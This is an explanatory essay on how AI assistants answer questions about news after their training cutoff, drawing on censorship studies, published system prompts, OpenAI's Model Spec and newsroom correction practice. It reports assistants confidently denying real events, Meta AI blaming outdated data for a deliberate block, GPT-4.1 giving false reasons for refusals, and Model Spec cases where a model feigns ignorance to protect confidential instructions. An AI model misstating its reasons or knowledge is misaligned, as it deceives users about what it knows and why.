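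A user can also ask rival assistants the same question. If several can describe the explosion and one can't, a lack of reporting isn't the cause. That assistant may be barred from discussing it, but it may also have a worse search index or not have run a search. Failure to search properly is the most likely reason ChatGPT and Perplexity denied Maduro's capture while Gemini and Claude reported it.

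Agreement among rival assistants is weaker evidence against suppression than it looks. Most of them gave no answer or a wrong one in the hour after Biden withdrew, some because of a rule and others because they lacked the news. Companies in one country may follow the same law, and competing models are trained on much of the same web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. If those outlets leave out an event, every model trained on that text may have the same gap, even if no AI company decided to hide anything.

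To test whether models refuse because censored Chinese text left gaps in their knowledge, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English and Chinese. All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as expected if there were such gaps. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so the gaps can't account for most of the refusals.

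When search is on, old training data no longer explains a missing answer. If an ordinary search engine shows the local paper's article and the assistant still finds nothing, the cause is either a retrieval gap or a ban on the subject. These are hard to tell apart, because the user gets no answer whether the newspaper blocks the assistant's crawler or the assistant's company blocks the subject. A ban can also stop the search from running, and the search engine itself may be filtered.

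The user can get around this by pasting the article into the conversation and asking for a summary, which is close to what Dai and colleagues did. If the assistant still declines, missing information can't be the cause, but the reason it gives may not be the real one either. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, yet it repeated more than 380 articles longer than one it had refused for length. Some models refused to repeat pages because the pages described events after the knowledge cutoff, but repeated other pages that did the same. A refusal to summarise this morning's article might therefore come from misplaced caution about recent claims rather than a political rule.

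A single screenshot of a refusal, or of an answer, is weak evidence about a company's policy. A model's replies to the same question vary, so it helps to repeat the question. When Dai and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models had started refusing pages about abortion, they ran several pages through GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in every earlier round.

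The wording of a refusal can also hint at its source. Noels and colleagues treated a refusal as *canned* if identical text appeared in reply to many different questions, since that suggests a rule outside the model. Refusals that the model composed itself were more ambiguous. When they asked the French model Mistral about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, the name of Mussolini's mistress, it replied that it worked only from data up to 2023. Their method counted this as a refusal, but the model had probably failed to recognise the name.

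Researchers disagree about whether to count false answers as censorship. Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it keeps the correct information from the user. For example, one Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Noels and colleagues exclude such answers because they think a company is unlikely to make its model hallucinate on purpose. Meta AI's "fictional event" answer would count as censorship in the first study but be excluded from the second.

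For breaking news, it seems safer not to count inaccurate answers as a sign of suppression, because models often deny real events they have no record of. The sign is also weak in Pan and Xu's own figures. The American models gave completely inaccurate answers to between 6% and 10% of the questions, and two of the four Chinese models were in the same range, at about 8%. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%.

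Readers can't tell from any of these signs why a company withheld something. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without requiring intent, because they often could not assess intent from outside. In Meta's case, the screenshots gave users good reason to suspect a block, but only Kaplan's statement, seventeen days after the shooting, confirmed it.

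## What developers tell assistants to say about events after the cutoff

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the rules they give their models, so outsiders can compare a model's reply about a recent event with what the company asked for. Anthropic's rules are in its system prompts, and OpenAI's are in the *Model Spec*, a document the company trains its models to follow.

### Anthropic's instructions about the cutoff

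Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 24 July, gives Opus 5's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026. In the September prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved the cutoff to the end of June and kept most of the passage. The passage is a single paragraph near the end of a long prompt, and Willison points out that this position suits caching. Today's date appears only there, so the software can process the unchanging text before it once and reuse the result.

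The paragraph gives Claude the role of "a highly informed individual" from the cutoff month who is talking to someone from today. A scientist back from a summer at a polar station without internet would be in a similar position. If someone told her in September about a coup in August, she would explain that she had been away rather than deny it, the way ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro. She would also know that a July election had probably produced a winner, even if she couldn't name one. Unlike her, a model doesn't remember being away and has only the date in its prompt to go on.

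Claude's response should depend on how the user brings up the event. If the user asks who runs the harbour, Claude should give the most recent name it has, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If the user asks whether there was an explosion this morning, Claude should reply that it can't know either way. If the user treats the explosion as fact and asks what caused it, Claude should neither confirm nor deny that it happened, unless it can search. Giving the name is reasonable because most officials stay in their jobs for years, so a name from a few months ago is probably still right. But if Claude also assumed that nothing had changed when asked about the explosion, and said there hadn't been one, it could be denying a real event.

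Anthropic wants Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, so a question about the Roman Empire needs no disclaimer. If Claude can't search, the cutoff is always relevant to questions about this morning's news. But Anthropic also wants disclaimers to be brief, and a model could shorten this one to "I can't confirm that" without giving the reason.

Under the September prompt, Claude should also point out when it can't verify a figure, name or fact it states, and admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. In July, Claude only had to flag uncertain memories and suggest a search. The new instructions cover questions such as how many people died at the harbour, where a plausible number is easy to invent.

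An assistant can also wrongly claim that it can't do something. Under the April prompt for Opus 4.7, which Willison quotes, Claude could give a reply such as "I don't have access to X" only after checking for hidden tools and finding nothing. The July and September prompts lack this instruction, perhaps because Anthropic moved it into the unpublished blocks that cover tools.

It is unclear whether the newer Fable 5.2 has the same instructions, or how often any Claude model follows them. The instructions matter most in chats without search, where Claude can't look up the claim.

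### Notices about single events

Opus 5's July prompt also includes a short news report about events at Anthropic that happened after the model's training data ended. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

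Without the notice, the general rule would have required Claude to neither confirm nor deny that Anthropic had withdrawn its newest models. Many users would have taken that as corporate evasion. Claude might instead have denied the suspension, because a government order taking a three-day-old chatbot offline sounds like a rumour. A denial would have contradicted Anthropic's apology to customers for the disruption on the Fable 5 launch page.

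The notice therefore tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny the suspension. Willison (2026) describes its purpose as preventing incorrect answers about the export controls. It is a good model for such notices, lacking only the date it was written. It is labeled as Claude's only source on the subject, links to Anthropic's statement, and warns that things may have changed since. It tells Claude to look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website.

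But by 24 July, the suspension had been over for more than three weeks. The notice could cover it in a few sentences because it had ended, whereas a notice about an unfolding event would need rewriting every hour or so. Even notices that change slowly need updating. Another notice in the July prompt explains why Opus 5 sometimes answers questions meant for Fable 5, and it quotes Anthropic's launch post. The quotation names Opus 5 as the substitute model, but one version of the post names Opus 4.8. Presumably, someone changed the name when Opus 5 came out.

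Newer training data can make a notice unnecessary, though sometimes it barely covers the event. Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't mention the suspension. The model's reliable knowledge runs to the end of June, which includes the suspension and the lifting of the controls, but Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Without search, Fable 5.1 may be able to describe the suspension but not how it ended. Nobody seems to have reported this.

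Anthropic kept the line about Donald Trump's presidency for longer. Opus 4.6's prompt still included it in February 2026, more than a year after the inauguration, and Anthropic dropped it two months later for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic decides which events get a notice and doesn't publish its criteria. These examples concern the American presidency and the company's own products. Many people will ask about these subjects, and a wrong answer would be embarrassing. If a smaller country changed its government in June, Opus 5 would have to name the old leader and say that this might be outdated. The choice of events is editorial but not sinister, since Anthropic can vouch for its own product news and nobody disputes who the American president is.

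Anthropic is also an interested party in the export controls story. In its notice, Anthropic asks Claude to give a fair account without personal opinions, but it links only to its own statement, so a user who wants the Commerce Department's side has to look for it.

Outsiders can at least read these notices and object to them. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025, which Willison overlooked when he wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The public learned of Google's and Microsoft's 2024 restrictions on election questions from the chatbots' stock replies and the companies' statements to the press. If either company now adds notices about particular events to its assistant's instructions, users can't easily find out.

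### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published rules are more general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, groups the rules around underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an earlier update in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

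In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the October 2026 version of the Spec similar in philosophy and practice to an earlier one. But he discusses the section on lying under its own heading among the changes, so its details may be different. The wording and examples that follow come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

Under that version, a model should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes counts as a lie of omission. A model arguably breaks this rule if it answers a question about this morning's events from memory and knowingly leaves out that fact.

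A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The need is greater when the model is less sure or a mistake would be more harmful. OpenAI lists an old knowledge cutoff among the causes of uncertainty. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved reply comes from a web search and gives a dated estimate, while a number from the 2022 census counts as a violation because it is probably out of date. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

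confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

OpenAI ranks giving no answer below a correct answer but above a wrong one, even a cautious one. Confident wrong answers rank last, and ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about the capture of Maduro is an example. OpenAI prefers that assistants express uncertainty in everyday phrases, such as "if my information is up to date", rather than percentages, unless someone asks for numbers.

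The Spec also covers instructions that limit an answer. If a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment would mislead the user, according to OpenAI. The Spec makes an exception for instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. By the same standard, Meta AI should have told users that it couldn't discuss the shooting in Butler, but it blamed outdated information.

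Most of these rules are only defaults. An explicit instruction from OpenAI, the developer or the user can override the rule against lying, and context alone can override the rule about uncertainty. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### When "I don't know" may be untrue

Under one provision, a model that can't give a straightforward answer without revealing protected information should answer "as if it did not know" that information. Protected information includes dangerous technical knowledge and instructions explicitly marked confidential.

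OpenAI's reason is that refusals can leak secrets. If a confidential instruction bans the word "delve", a user could try to reconstruct the text by guessing one word at a time. If the model refuses only when a guess is right, each refusal confirms a guess. In OpenAI's example, the user asks whether the model has recently seen the phrase "Never use the word" and demands a yes or no. The model replies "NO", which OpenAI marks as correct and labels a lie. In another example, a user describes how to mix chemicals into a weapon and asks whether the model knows of any uses for the method. The model is supposed to reply that it isn't aware of any.

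OpenAI has a ranking for these cases too:

good answer > refusal > lie of omission > lie of commission > revealing confidential information

A user who has read this can no longer be certain that "I don't know" means the model doesn't know. But a model may not lie to protect an instruction that merely seems private, and OpenAI expects the provision to apply extremely rarely in normal use. It would not cover an explosion at a harbour, which is a public event and neither dangerous technical knowledge nor a confidential instruction.

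The provision could still affect a conversation about the news. A company could build an assistant on OpenAI's model, forbid it to discuss the explosion and mark that instruction as strictly confidential. If a user asked about the explosion, the model should refuse, because refusing ranks above lying. If the user then kept probing for the instruction, the model might deny having one.

Developers can more directly make a model feign ignorance by overriding the rule against lying. OpenAI gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose developer has told it to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI counts Fred's reply, "I'm not sure," as correct, but warns developers that misleading people may break its usage policies. A developer could presumably write a similar instruction about a news event.

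OpenAI promises that its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, should give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. So an "I don't know" from ChatGPT is better evidence that the model lacks the information than the same answer from an unfamiliar company's assistant, even if both use the same model.

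The subject of the question matters even more. If, to use invented numbers, the confidentiality provision caused one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's "I don't know" replies about this morning's news, the reply would be true 99.99% of the time. For questions about making nerve gas, a large share of such replies could be feigned. The provision is therefore hardly a reason to doubt an "I don't know" about the harbour. It may still do some damage to trust, because anyone who already suspects a cover-up could use a screenshot of the words "answer as if it did not know" as persuasive evidence.

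### What suspended judgement costs

Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny can be tested with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the event the user describes is real. Suppose that denying a real event does 10 units of harm, confirming a false one also does 10, and suspending judgement always costs 1, because the user leaves without an answer. The expected costs are

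deny: 10*p*

confirm: 10(1 − *p*)

suspend: 1

If *p* is 0.3, the expected penalty is 3 for denying, 7 for confirming and 1 for suspending. Suspending has the lowest expected penalty whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

Other costs give other ranges. If denying a real event costs *D*, confirming a false one costs *C* and suspending costs *S*, then suspending is best when

*S* ÷ *D* < *p* < 1 − *S* ÷ *C*

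The table shows this range for some invented costs.

| Situation | *D* | *C* | *S* | Suspending is best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Rumour that a named person has died | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Danger close to the user | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| User has nowhere else to look | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| User takes the reply as proof of a cover-up | 10 | 10 | 6 | never |

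The last row matters most for the wording of the reply. With *D* and *C* at 10, suspending judgement stops being worthwhile once its harm reaches 5. An unexplained refusal that convinces someone of a cover-up could do that much harm, but giving a clear reason might reduce it to 1.

When the user may be in danger, the assistant can give safety advice without confirming the event. For example, it can tell someone on the quay to move away and call the emergency services even if it can't confirm an explosion. Moving away does little harm if the report is false, so the advice can be right even when the report is unlikely to be true.

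Anthropic's instruction has no exception for claims that are very unlikely or very likely to be true, so following it literally would sometimes be silly. If a user mentions that the Moon broke in half this morning, Claude can safely deny it. The men's World Cup final was scheduled for 19 July 2026, after Fable 5.1's cutoff. If a user mentions in September that it took place, Claude can reasonably accept that, but not the score the user gives.

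The case for a fixed rule is that models can be badly wrong about *p*. A model that puts the probability of a raid on Caracas at 1% will calculate an expected loss of only 0.1 from denying that it happened. If the true probability, given everything the user has seen, is 50%, the expected loss is 5. Suspending judgment has a loss of 1 in either case, so it limits the damage when the model's estimate is poor. Estimates are likely to be worst for surprising events.

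Models could also improve their estimates by taking the question itself into account. Before anyone asks, the probability of a serious explosion at a particular harbour this morning might be 1 in 10,000. At that level, denial looks like the cheapest reply by far. But people rarely ask about explosions that nobody has reported. If *p*₀ is the probability before the question, and a user is *k* times more likely to ask when the explosion is real, then

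*p* = *p*₀*k* ÷ [*p*₀*k* + (1 − *p*₀)]

With *k* at 5,000, the probability rises from 0.01% to about 33%. The expected loss from denying is now 3.3, while the loss from suspending judgment is still 1. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro is consistent with relying on how likely such a raid was in general and giving too little weight to the fact that someone was asking about it.

The question is weaker evidence when a hoax is spreading, because thousands of people may ask about an explosion that never happened. If *k* is only 50, the probability is about 0.5%, and denial is again the reply with the lowest expected loss. Users also misremember details, and some ask about invented events to test a chatbot. An assistant that can search should do so. Without search, it can't tell which of these situations it is in, which is another reason to suspend judgement.

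### Does it sound like official secrecy?

People who hear the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" tend to assume that the speaker knows the answer and is hiding it. In 1975, a journalist asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and lawyers still call this a Glomar response.

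Anthropic uses "neither confirm nor deny" for cases where Claude doesn't know. The CIA uses the phrase to withhold information, and OpenAI's Spec uses nearly the same words in that sense in its guidance that a model should avoid "confirming or denying the existence of confidential instructions". A user told "I can neither confirm nor deny that" can't tell whether the assistant lacks the information or is withholding it.

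The objection is right about the wording, but Anthropic's phrase is an instruction to the model and doesn't have to appear in the reply. Claude could write, "I can't search in this chat and my information stops in June, so I don't know whether there was an explosion this morning. If you turn on web search, I can check." This reply still suspends judgement, but it makes clear that Claude lacks the information.

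This explanation also gives the user something to test. A company hiding the explosion could easily have its assistant blame old training data, the explanation Meta's assistant gave. Blaming a search setting would be riskier, because the user can change it. If the user turns on search and Claude then reports the explosion, the explanation was probably true. If Claude still finds nothing while the local paper's story is easy to find, the user has more reason to be suspicious than before.

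Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has let Claude decline when users demand a one-word answer on a complex or contested issue. Willison sees this as a defence against people who force a chatbot into a short answer and post the screenshot. When a user insists on a yes or no about an unfolding event, Claude can truthfully say "I don't know", which is nearly as short.

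## How newsrooms report and correct an unfinished story

An assistant without search may only be able to say "I don't know" when asked about an explosion that happened this morning. A newsroom in the first hour usually has a little more, perhaps one call to the fire brigade, a reader's photograph and a rumour about the cause. News agencies have spent decades working out how to publish such partial information without presenting it as a finished account. An assistant whose search returns a single short article could use many of the same methods.

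### Publishing before the facts are settled

Reuters' *The Drill for Breaking News* (2019) sets out a sequence of formats that starts with the alert, a line of up to 100 characters in capitals. A newsbreak, updates and a wrap-up follow as reporters learn more. Even the alert has to name its source, with rare exceptions such as routine company results. "EXPLOSION AT HARBOUR, SEVERAL INJURED - FIRE BRIGADE" names the fire brigade as the source and takes only 52 characters. A chat reply almost always has room to name its source too.

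The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, wants a source for any disputable fact that its own staff didn't witness, gather or confirm. The AP's *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* requires the source to be in the same sentence as the fact. An assistant never witnesses anything, so by this standard every disputable fact in its reply needs a source. A row of links at the end shows which pages the system fetched, but not which page supports a claim such as "three injured". The AP's *Telling the Story* also requires reporters to credit the original source of anything they take from the internet, so if ten websites carry the same agency story, the source to credit is the agency.

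Newsrooms also look for a second source. The American public broadcaster PBS generally wants two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a programme includes breaking news. In *Breaking News*, an older note for its website's journalists, the BBC also asks for two sources but allows exceptions. The UK desk could sometimes run a story sourced only to the Press Association, a British news agency, but treated a specific death toll with caution until the BBC had confirmed it. One story could therefore contain facts checked to different standards. The BBC replaced its main editorial guidelines in September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

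A second source helps only if it is independent. Suppose each of two sources is wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong one time in a hundred. If one copied from the other, both are still wrong one time in ten. Reuters' *Standards & Values* forbids journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. An assistant can easily break this rule by accident, as Perplexity's account on X may have done with the rumour about Chinese cargo planes.

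Many news sites cover an unfolding event on a *live page*, a list of short, timestamped entries with the newest at the top. The timestamps show readers that "three injured" dates from 10:15 and "two dead" from 11:40, so the entries don't contradict each other. If an assistant merges both reports into one paragraph without giving the times, readers lose that information.

Reuters tells its journalists to be explicit about what they don't know. Another part of the old BBC guidance gives the same advice and recommends the phrase "details are sketchy", partly because it adds drama. News sites often present this as two lists, one of what reporters have established and one of what they haven't.

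Reuters aims to report facts, not rumours, but a rumour can move a financial market, and its readers then need to know why prices are falling. Reporters try to confirm or disprove the rumour, and in exceptional cases Reuters publishes before they have done either. An assistant is in a similar position whenever someone asks it about a rumour, because the user has already heard it and silence doesn't protect them from it. The assistant can report that the claim is circulating, say who is making it, and state that it has found no confirmation.

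AP also has rules for explaining what is missing from a story. If reporters can't reach someone whom a story portrays badly, they have to describe how they tried. They also must not write that someone declined to comment if that person is the story's anonymous source. An assistant could follow the first rule by describing the queries it ran when a search finds nothing. The second would rule out blaming old information when the assistant has been blocked from answering, as Meta AI did after the Butler shooting.

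### Southport, version by version

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police arrested him the same day, and people online were soon falsely claiming that the suspect was an asylum seeker. The next evening, a crowd attacked the town's mosque, and riots followed in other towns and cities.

The official account of the suspect changed several times. Merseyside's chief constable, Serena Kennedy, described the first versions to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Stephen Parkinson gave the prosecutors' account in a letter, *Process and guidance around publication of prosecution information* (2025). He heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales.

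| Date | What the authorities made public | What they still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2024, evening | Two children have died; the suspect is 17, lives in Banks, near Southport, and is "originally from Cardiff" | Name, religion, background |
| Several hours later | He was born in Cardiff | The same |
| 30 July | A third girl has died; the name circulating online is wrong | The same |
| 1 August, just after midnight | Prosecutors have charged him | The same |
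| 1 August, later | His name | Religion, background |
| October | Further charges, over the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda manual | Religion, how police found these items, rest of his background |
| January 2025 | He pleads guilty, and his earlier conviction becomes public | Religion, which the police never released |

The first of Parkinson's three categories of withheld facts is the suspect's identity. The law automatically bars anyone from naming a person under 18 who appears in a youth court. When the case moved to the Crown Court on 1 August, the judge could decide whether to keep the suspect anonymous. Prosecutors asked for six more days of anonymity while they finished arrangements to protect the family. The judge refused, partly because continued secrecy would let others "spread misinformation, in a vacuum".

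The second category was background that might matter at trial, including an earlier conviction, referrals to the government's counter-terrorism programme, and an attempt to visit his old school a week before the murders. Once someone has been arrested, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 makes it an offence to publish anything that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the case, even unintentionally. If the judge had excluded the earlier conviction from evidence, jurors who had read about it in July might still have remembered it.

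The third category is facts with no bearing on the trial, such as the suspect's age, place of birth and religion. Here the police could decide for themselves, within data protection law.

Late on 31 July, Kennedy wanted to include the suspect's religion in her statement about the charges, because Muslims were facing hate crimes over a murder that had nothing to do with their faith. Merseyside recorded about 170 hate crimes that week, compared with about 130 normally. Local prosecutors objected for roughly 90 minutes, and she removed the reference to religion. At 11:30 p.m., the CPS's national press team emailed to say it had no objection, but Kennedy and her colleagues were already preparing for the press conference and didn't see the message.

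Kennedy told MPs that the local prosecutors were worried about the effect on the criminal justice process, but Parkinson writes that nobody ever suggested a risk to the trial. If Parkinson is right, the police withheld the name and the background because of legal limits, but withheld the religion because of a disagreement and an unread email.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that the lack of published information had allowed misinformation to grow. The committee could not tell whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder, and Kennedy had told MPs the same.

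The order of events supports their caution. About 70 people moved towards the mosque at 19:40 on 30 July, and the violence began within seven minutes of their arrival. That was more than a day before the argument over religion, so the missing paragraph could have affected only the later riots. By the time the violence began, the police had also announced that the suspect was born in Cardiff, which should have weakened the asylum-seeker story. False claims spread more easily when information is missing, but publishing a fact doesn't automatically remove them. Some of the crowd may not have seen the announcement, and others may not have believed it.

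### What British police may now release

On 13 August 2025, police leaders issued interim guidance for England and Wales on disclosing suspects' ethnicity and nationality. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) asks forces to consider releasing both details when they charge someone in a high-profile or sensitive case. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police issue new national guidance for disclosing suspects details* lists possible grounds for release, including a risk to public safety and a large amount of false information about the incident. Each force still decides whether to release the details.

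The interim guidance applied when a suspect was charged, which in Southport came after the mosque attack. Police could already release a suspect's ethnicity and nationality sooner. Shortly after a car drove into crowds in Liverpool in May 2025, Merseyside Police announced that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man, according to BBC News' *Police told they can reveal suspects' ethnicity in high-profile cases*.

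Warwickshire Police, by contrast, did not give the immigration status of two men it had charged over the alleged rape of a 12-year-old girl in Nuneaton. The political party Reform UK accused the force of a cover-up. The force replied that it had followed official guidance, which did not include sharing such details. But according to another version of the BBC News story, the guidance did not stop police from giving a charged person's nationality or asylum status. Because the force was free to share those details, citing the guidance was a weak answer to the accusation.

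Permanent guidance followed in February 2026. Police Professional's *New guidance on sharing information with the public* (2026) reports that the guidance covers nationality and ethnicity at different stages of an investigation, and that forces are expected to challenge false claims that may affect public safety or justice. The Society of Editors' *Policing Media Charter* (2026), which came out of two years of talks between police and media, sets out how journalists and press officers should deal with each other.

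The law may also change. In November 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that contempt rules on publication should apply from charge instead of arrest. It thinks a suspect's name, age, nationality or religion "will generally not create risk", according to Meadows (2025). But McNamara and Schaefer explain that it did not propose a list of facts that are always safe to publish, because the risk depends on the case.

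### Cologne and the missing report

On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men robbed and sexually assaulted women around Cologne's central station. Police eventually received more than 1,000 complaints, hundreds of them about sexual offences. No court rule restricted reporting on the attacks, but on the morning of 1 January the police issued a press release describing the celebrations as largely peaceful. The police chief later admitted that this was wrong. Any reporter or search engine that relied on the release would have repeated the mistake.

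Local newspapers soon reported the assaults, and on 4 January the police chief held a press conference about them. ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, still left the assaults out of its seven o'clock news that evening because the editors had postponed the story for a day to get more interviews. ZDF's deputy editor-in-chief, Elmar Theveßen, apologised on Facebook the next day. He wrote that the news had been clear enough and that the programme should at least have reported the incidents.

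Witnesses had described many of the attackers as Arab or North African, and Germany had just taken in very large numbers of refugees, so critics saw the delay as an attempt to protect migrants. Hans-Peter Friedrich, a former interior minister, spoke of a "cartel of silence" among the media. Theveßen's more ordinary explanation is quite plausible, since editors often hold a story to improve it. But ZDF gave it only after the accusation, so it sounded like an excuse.

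In 2017, the German Press Council loosened its rule on naming suspects' origins. Journalists had been supposed to mention a suspect's ethnic or religious background only if it helped readers understand the crime. The Council replaced this with a test of justified public interest, and British police made a similar change eight years later.

### Would giving the reason have helped?

In Southport, explaining why the suspect's name was being withheld probably would have helped. The police could have cited the law on suspects under 18 and said that a judge would soon be able to decide whether to release the name. Anyone could have looked up the law, and the hearing would have shown within days whether the explanation was honest.

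But people wanted to know whether the attacker was an asylum seeker or a Muslim, and explaining why his name was withheld wouldn't have told them. The police also had no comparable reason to give for withholding his religion. They could have truthfully said that they and the prosecutors disagreed, but that would hardly have calmed anyone.

ZDF's case is different because any explanation for its silence, such as "We are waiting for interviews about the assaults in Cologne," would itself have reported the assaults. Once an editor has confirmed a serious public event, the reasons for delay nearly always concern the details, so the newsroom can report the event itself in one sentence.

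After the shooting in Butler, Meta's assistant could likewise have confirmed that it happened, explained that Meta was limiting the assistant's answers while reports conflicted, and linked to a news site. The Southport and Cologne cases don't prove that such a reply would have worked, because nobody can know whether a better statement would have changed what happened there.

### Updates, clarifications and corrections

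News changes for different reasons, and newsrooms try to show readers which one applies. The Southport story supplies most of the examples.

| Type of change | Example | How a newsroom usually marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Update: something new has happened or become known | The death toll rises from two to three | A new time, and often a new headline |
| Clarification: the earlier wording was accurate but could mislead | "Originally from Cardiff" becomes "born in Cardiff" | A note explaining what the wording meant |
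| Correction: the earlier report was wrong | A website withdraws the false name it gave for the suspect | A note labelled "correction", with the right fact |

The line between a clarification and a correction is often unclear. Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, examined a newsroom memo that limited clarifications to rare cases and required a senior editor's approval, but didn't explain how they differed from corrections. A newsroom that dislikes admitting mistakes can use this ambiguity to label a correction as a clarification. AP therefore forbids its staff to use words such as "clarifies", "fixes" or "minor edits" when they correct a factual error.

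Reuters sorts its errors by seriousness. It reissues a story marked "CORRECTED" for a substantive error, including a wrong name or number, and issues a "REFILE" for a lesser one. Reuters also forbids journalists to bury a mistake in a later update, which is tempting while an event is unfolding. If an agency wrongly reports five deaths and the true number later reaches six, a story headlined "death toll rises to six" hides the error.

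An assistant can easily blur updates and corrections. Suppose it reports no deaths at the harbour at 11:00 and two deaths at 11:30. The user can't tell whether two people died in between or the first reply missed something. The assistant can often tell by comparing the time on its new source with the time of its earlier reply. If the new source is from 11:20, the second reply is an update, but if it is from 10:40, the assistant should call the second reply a correction.

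A correction also has to reach the people who saw the mistake. AP once reported that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had died after a beating. He had survived, and AP corrected the story six days later. But Poynter (2018) found that the false version stayed on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News, Fox News and others. AP asks its customers to carry its corrections but can't make them do it. If an assistant's search returns one of the old copies, it will repeat the false report of his death and cite a well-known news outlet.

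British broadcasters must correct significant mistakes where their audience will notice. In February 2021, a reporter on the BBC's six o'clock television news misreported whether the politician Alex Salmond thought Nicola Sturgeon should resign as Scotland's first minister. The programme didn't acknowledge or correct the mistake on air, and the regulator, Ofcom, found it in breach of the broadcasting code (*BBC News at Six*, 2022). By the same logic, an AI assistant should correct a mistaken answer in the conversation where it appeared.

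### What corrections do to belief and trust

In a 1994 experiment that resembled an unfolding news story, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one stated that the cupboard had been empty. Readers generally remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke. They did this much less when the correction also gave another cause, arson.

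This may be part of why the police denial in Southport achieved so little. On 30 July, the police could say that the circulating name was wrong, but the law stopped them from giving the right one. An assistant that replies "that rumour is false" has the same weakness if it can't add what did happen.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky later combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false information. The remaining effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original mistake, and worse when time had passed or people had heard the false claim repeatedly. Both findings are reasons for an assistant to correct its own mistakes quickly rather than leave them to a fact-checker.

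Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, and found no case where a correction made people believe a false claim more strongly. Some researchers had feared this would happen, but that fear is a poor reason to leave a mistake uncorrected.

*The Corrections Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, found that a news outlet's corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. Many journalists believe instead that admitting mistakes makes readers trust them more, and the American Press Institute quotes the technology writer Mathew Ingram to that effect. Trusting News, a project that advises newsrooms, reports that fewer than half of American adults think journalists admit their errors at least some of the time.

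Some of that loss is reasonable. A reader who never sees the correction may trust the outlet more only because they don't know it was wrong. A single experiment also can't show what happens over years, when a reputation for admitting errors might earn more trust than the corrections lose. Still, the result gives AI companies a reason not to correct their chatbots' errors. Rivals, readers or a regulator may expose a newspaper that hides an error, but a chatbot's error may have had only one reader, who hasn't noticed it. Telling that reader would reduce their trust in the company, with no visible gain.

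### The newsroom and the assistant compared

Assistants can use most of the methods newsrooms have for writing a provisional story, because these concern wording, but few of the methods for correcting a story after publication, because these depend on a page that everyone can see.

| Newsroom practice | What an assistant can do in its reply | What would need a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Name the source of each fact | Put the source in the same sentence | Nothing |
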